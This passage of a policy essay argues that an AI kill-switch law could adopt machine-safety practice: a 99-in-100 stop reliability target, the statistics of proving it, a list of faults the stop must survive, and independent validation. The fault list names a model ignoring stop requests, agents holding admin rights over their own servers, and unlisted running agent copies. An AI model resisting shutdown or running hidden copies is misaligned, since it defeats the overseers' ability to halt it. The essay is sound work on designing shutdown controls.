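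Following machine standards would then mean adding a required reliability. ISO 13849-1 uses failure rates per hour, which don't suit a stop that a provider may need once in several years, so the requirement would have to limit the share of attempts that fail. For instance, the stop might have to end all output within one minute in at least 99 of every 100 attempts.

That is a modest figure, but it is hard to demonstrate. A company needs roughly 300 tests in a row without a failure to be 95 per cent confident of meeting the requirement, because if the failure rate were exactly one in a hundred, the company would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. With monthly tests, that takes 25 years. After a year of monthly tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 22 per cent at the same level of confidence.

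A large provider could test more often by stopping one group of servers at a time while the others serve its customers. But the groups probably share a shutdown script and an identity system, so one mistake could make the stop fail in all of them at once. Hundreds of successful tests under normal conditions would provide little evidence of how likely that is. The machine standards do not rely on a failure rate alone either.

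The clause would therefore also need a list of faults that the stop has to survive. For an AI provider it might include these:

- the model ignores every request to stop
- the agent program has administrator rights on its own server
- the identity system is unavailable
- the control plane reports "stopped" while the server is still running
- a copy of the agent is running that no register lists

To exclude a fault, a company would have to record why it can't happen, as a machine builder does for a short circuit between two protected wires. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to write down why 1,200 agents on related tasks could not communicate, and someone might have questioned that reasoning before the test began.

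To validate the stop against this list, a tester from outside the development team would create each fault, trigger the stop, and confirm from independent measurements that the output has ended and that the system can't restart by itself. The company would repeat the affected tests after every relevant change, such as a new model or new permissions for its agents. If a test failed, the agents concerned would stay off until somebody had repaired the stop, with no 30-day allowance.

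Legislators should probably put the principle in the statute and leave the numbers and the fault list to a standard, which experts can revise more quickly. The Kill Switch Act already provides for standards on shutting systems down. If companies that followed them were presumed to comply with the law, as machine makers are in the EU, even voluntary standards could strongly influence what companies do.
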